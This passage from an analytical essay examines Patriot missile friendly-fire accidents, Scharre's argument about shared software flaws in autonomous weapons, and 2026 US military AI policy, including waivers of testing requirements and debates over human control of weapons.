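The Patriot battery shot down the Tornado mostly because it misidentified the aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report says earlier tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying objects it tracked. The Defense Science Board adds that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that twelve years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. The war added live missiles, a crowded sky and a battery missing some of its equipment.

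If Hawley is right, the F/A-18 case is better evidence for Sagan, because the order that raised readiness also set off the launch, so the alert itself would have created the path to the accident. But the standby rule was meant as an extra safeguard. If the launchers had already been at ready, a battery in automatic mode would presumably have fired at the false track without any order. The rule failed because an order that sounded harmless could cancel it. In semi-automatic mode, somebody would have had to authorise the shot itself. In Central Command's version, the change in readiness played no known part.

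A fairly accurate system could do so badly because real missiles were so rare. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, but the same two mistakes were 18 per cent of the 11 American engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, they would have been about 0.2 per cent. The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks of that kind and poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

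Wartime pressure sometimes tightened safeguards. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is approaching, so Hawley thinks the ban in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Commanders accepted a greater risk from Iraqi missiles to reduce the risk of hitting another friendly aircraft, and no more missiles came.

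### One mistake across a whole fleet

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security uses the Patriot cases to warn about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), he argues that such weapons can be both complex and tightly coupled, which makes them prone to the normal accidents Perrow described.

Scharre argues that the risk depends heavily on how much damage a faulty weapon can do before somebody stops it. He compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a single-use drone, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into any radar that fits its criteria. If both had the same flaw in their targeting software, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. A reusable autonomous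 drone with the same flaw could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Identical weapons also share their flaws. Suppose a force sends out 100 drones, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. The average number of failures is 0.1 per operation, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more drones fail in the same operation is practically zero. If they all come from one software flaw that the same conditions trigger in every drone, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all 100 fail at once. A force could therefore have a good average safety record and still run a small risk of a massacre.

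People vary more than software does, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake. He also credits people with stopping the Patriot errors from multiplying. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning computer reported five American missiles on 26 September 1983. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

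However, automation can be more consistent than a tired crew. A computer would not have been short of sleep, as MacNeil and his navigator were in 1973. Scharre accepts much of this argument. He praises C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, because it tracks friendly aircraft more reliably than people could and automatically blocks fire around them. A person still approves each target. Hawley goes further and thinks that large missile attacks could overwhelm human operators and so require a nearly autonomous defence.

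Differences between people also protect less against mistakes when crews have the same training and rely on the same kind of equipment. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, people in three places made the same mistake and reinforced one another. Petrov caught the computer's error because he compared its report with his own idea of what an attack would look like. Hawley concludes from the Patriot that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

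The part of Scharre's argument most relevant to alerts concerns a crisis, when commanders might want autonomous drones to patrol a tense border because they would react quickly and put no pilot at risk. A drone could start a war by attacking a genuine enemy target that its commander had not meant to hit. The two sides' drones could also react to each other in ways that neither side had predicted. Scharre compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no equivalent authority can halt the fighting in a war.

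### The American AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become "AI-first". In his strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend.

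Several of Hegseth's orders would leave less time for checks. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Officials must measure how quickly projects deploy AI and how much people use it, but he did not ask for a specific measure of errors. One project, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

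The orders on safeguards are harder to interpret. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes testing, evaluation and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as one of the obstacles, although the order, read literally, could mean removing whatever slows testing down. He also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes similar remarks, in which he called such barriers "operational risks".

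A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air Defense Command gave its commanders similar freedom on 26 October 1962, but only at DEFCON 3 or above. Their waivers would lapse when the alert ended, whereas Hegseth set no end date. But a board that considers requirements one at a time could list what it has waived, while the air defence staff in 1962 did not know which limits they could ignore.

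The memorandum shows that the department's leaders wanted faster deployment and created a power to waive safeguards, but it is not evidence that the board has waived a particular test or that a system failed as a result. The British inquiry into the Tornado, by contrast, documents which protections were missing on the night and how each one mattered.

Moving faster could also make weapons safer. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the Patriot's identification problem after so many exercises had exposed it. Hawley blames a development process in which serious testing comes so late that there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days, followed by quick updates, which could shorten such delays. But Hawley also thinks crews need long practice, including with difficult cases, to learn when to trust a system. If a new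 model replaces the old one every few months, some of that experience may no longer apply.

#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for drones and other autonomous systems (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to advance these capabilities across all the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), and each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, a memorandum set deadlines for the work, with the aim of starting operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

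A joint command might catch conflicts like the one SAC and ADC missed when they planned to use the same airfields. It might also encourage the services to share software, which would spread any flaw more widely. Tucker (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command is "not starting from scratch". If it follows Hawley's advice, it will test prototypes with experienced crews while engineers can still change the design.

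### Rules on human control

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. According to Scharre, the first version set detailed requirements to make "unintended engagements", uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, less likely and less harmful. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of it, except where a statute requires the same thing. Hegseth does not mention the directive in his memorandum, but he orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

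Hawley doubts that broad rules on human control achieve much. For about twenty years, Patriot units had worked under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He writes that people claimed to meet it even when the control amounted to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The United States and China made similarly broad promises in November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the two sides had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026). No written statement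 released after the talks included that agreement.

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat (2026) reported that experts have two years to draft the text, but that the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

The drafters will need to define what the person in control must be able to do. A person approved the launch that destroyed the Tornado, so a rule that only required human involvement would have allowed that launch. The British inquiry's findings suggest stricter conditions, since the crew needed time to see whether a doubtful track would change and a source of information other than the weapon's own computer.
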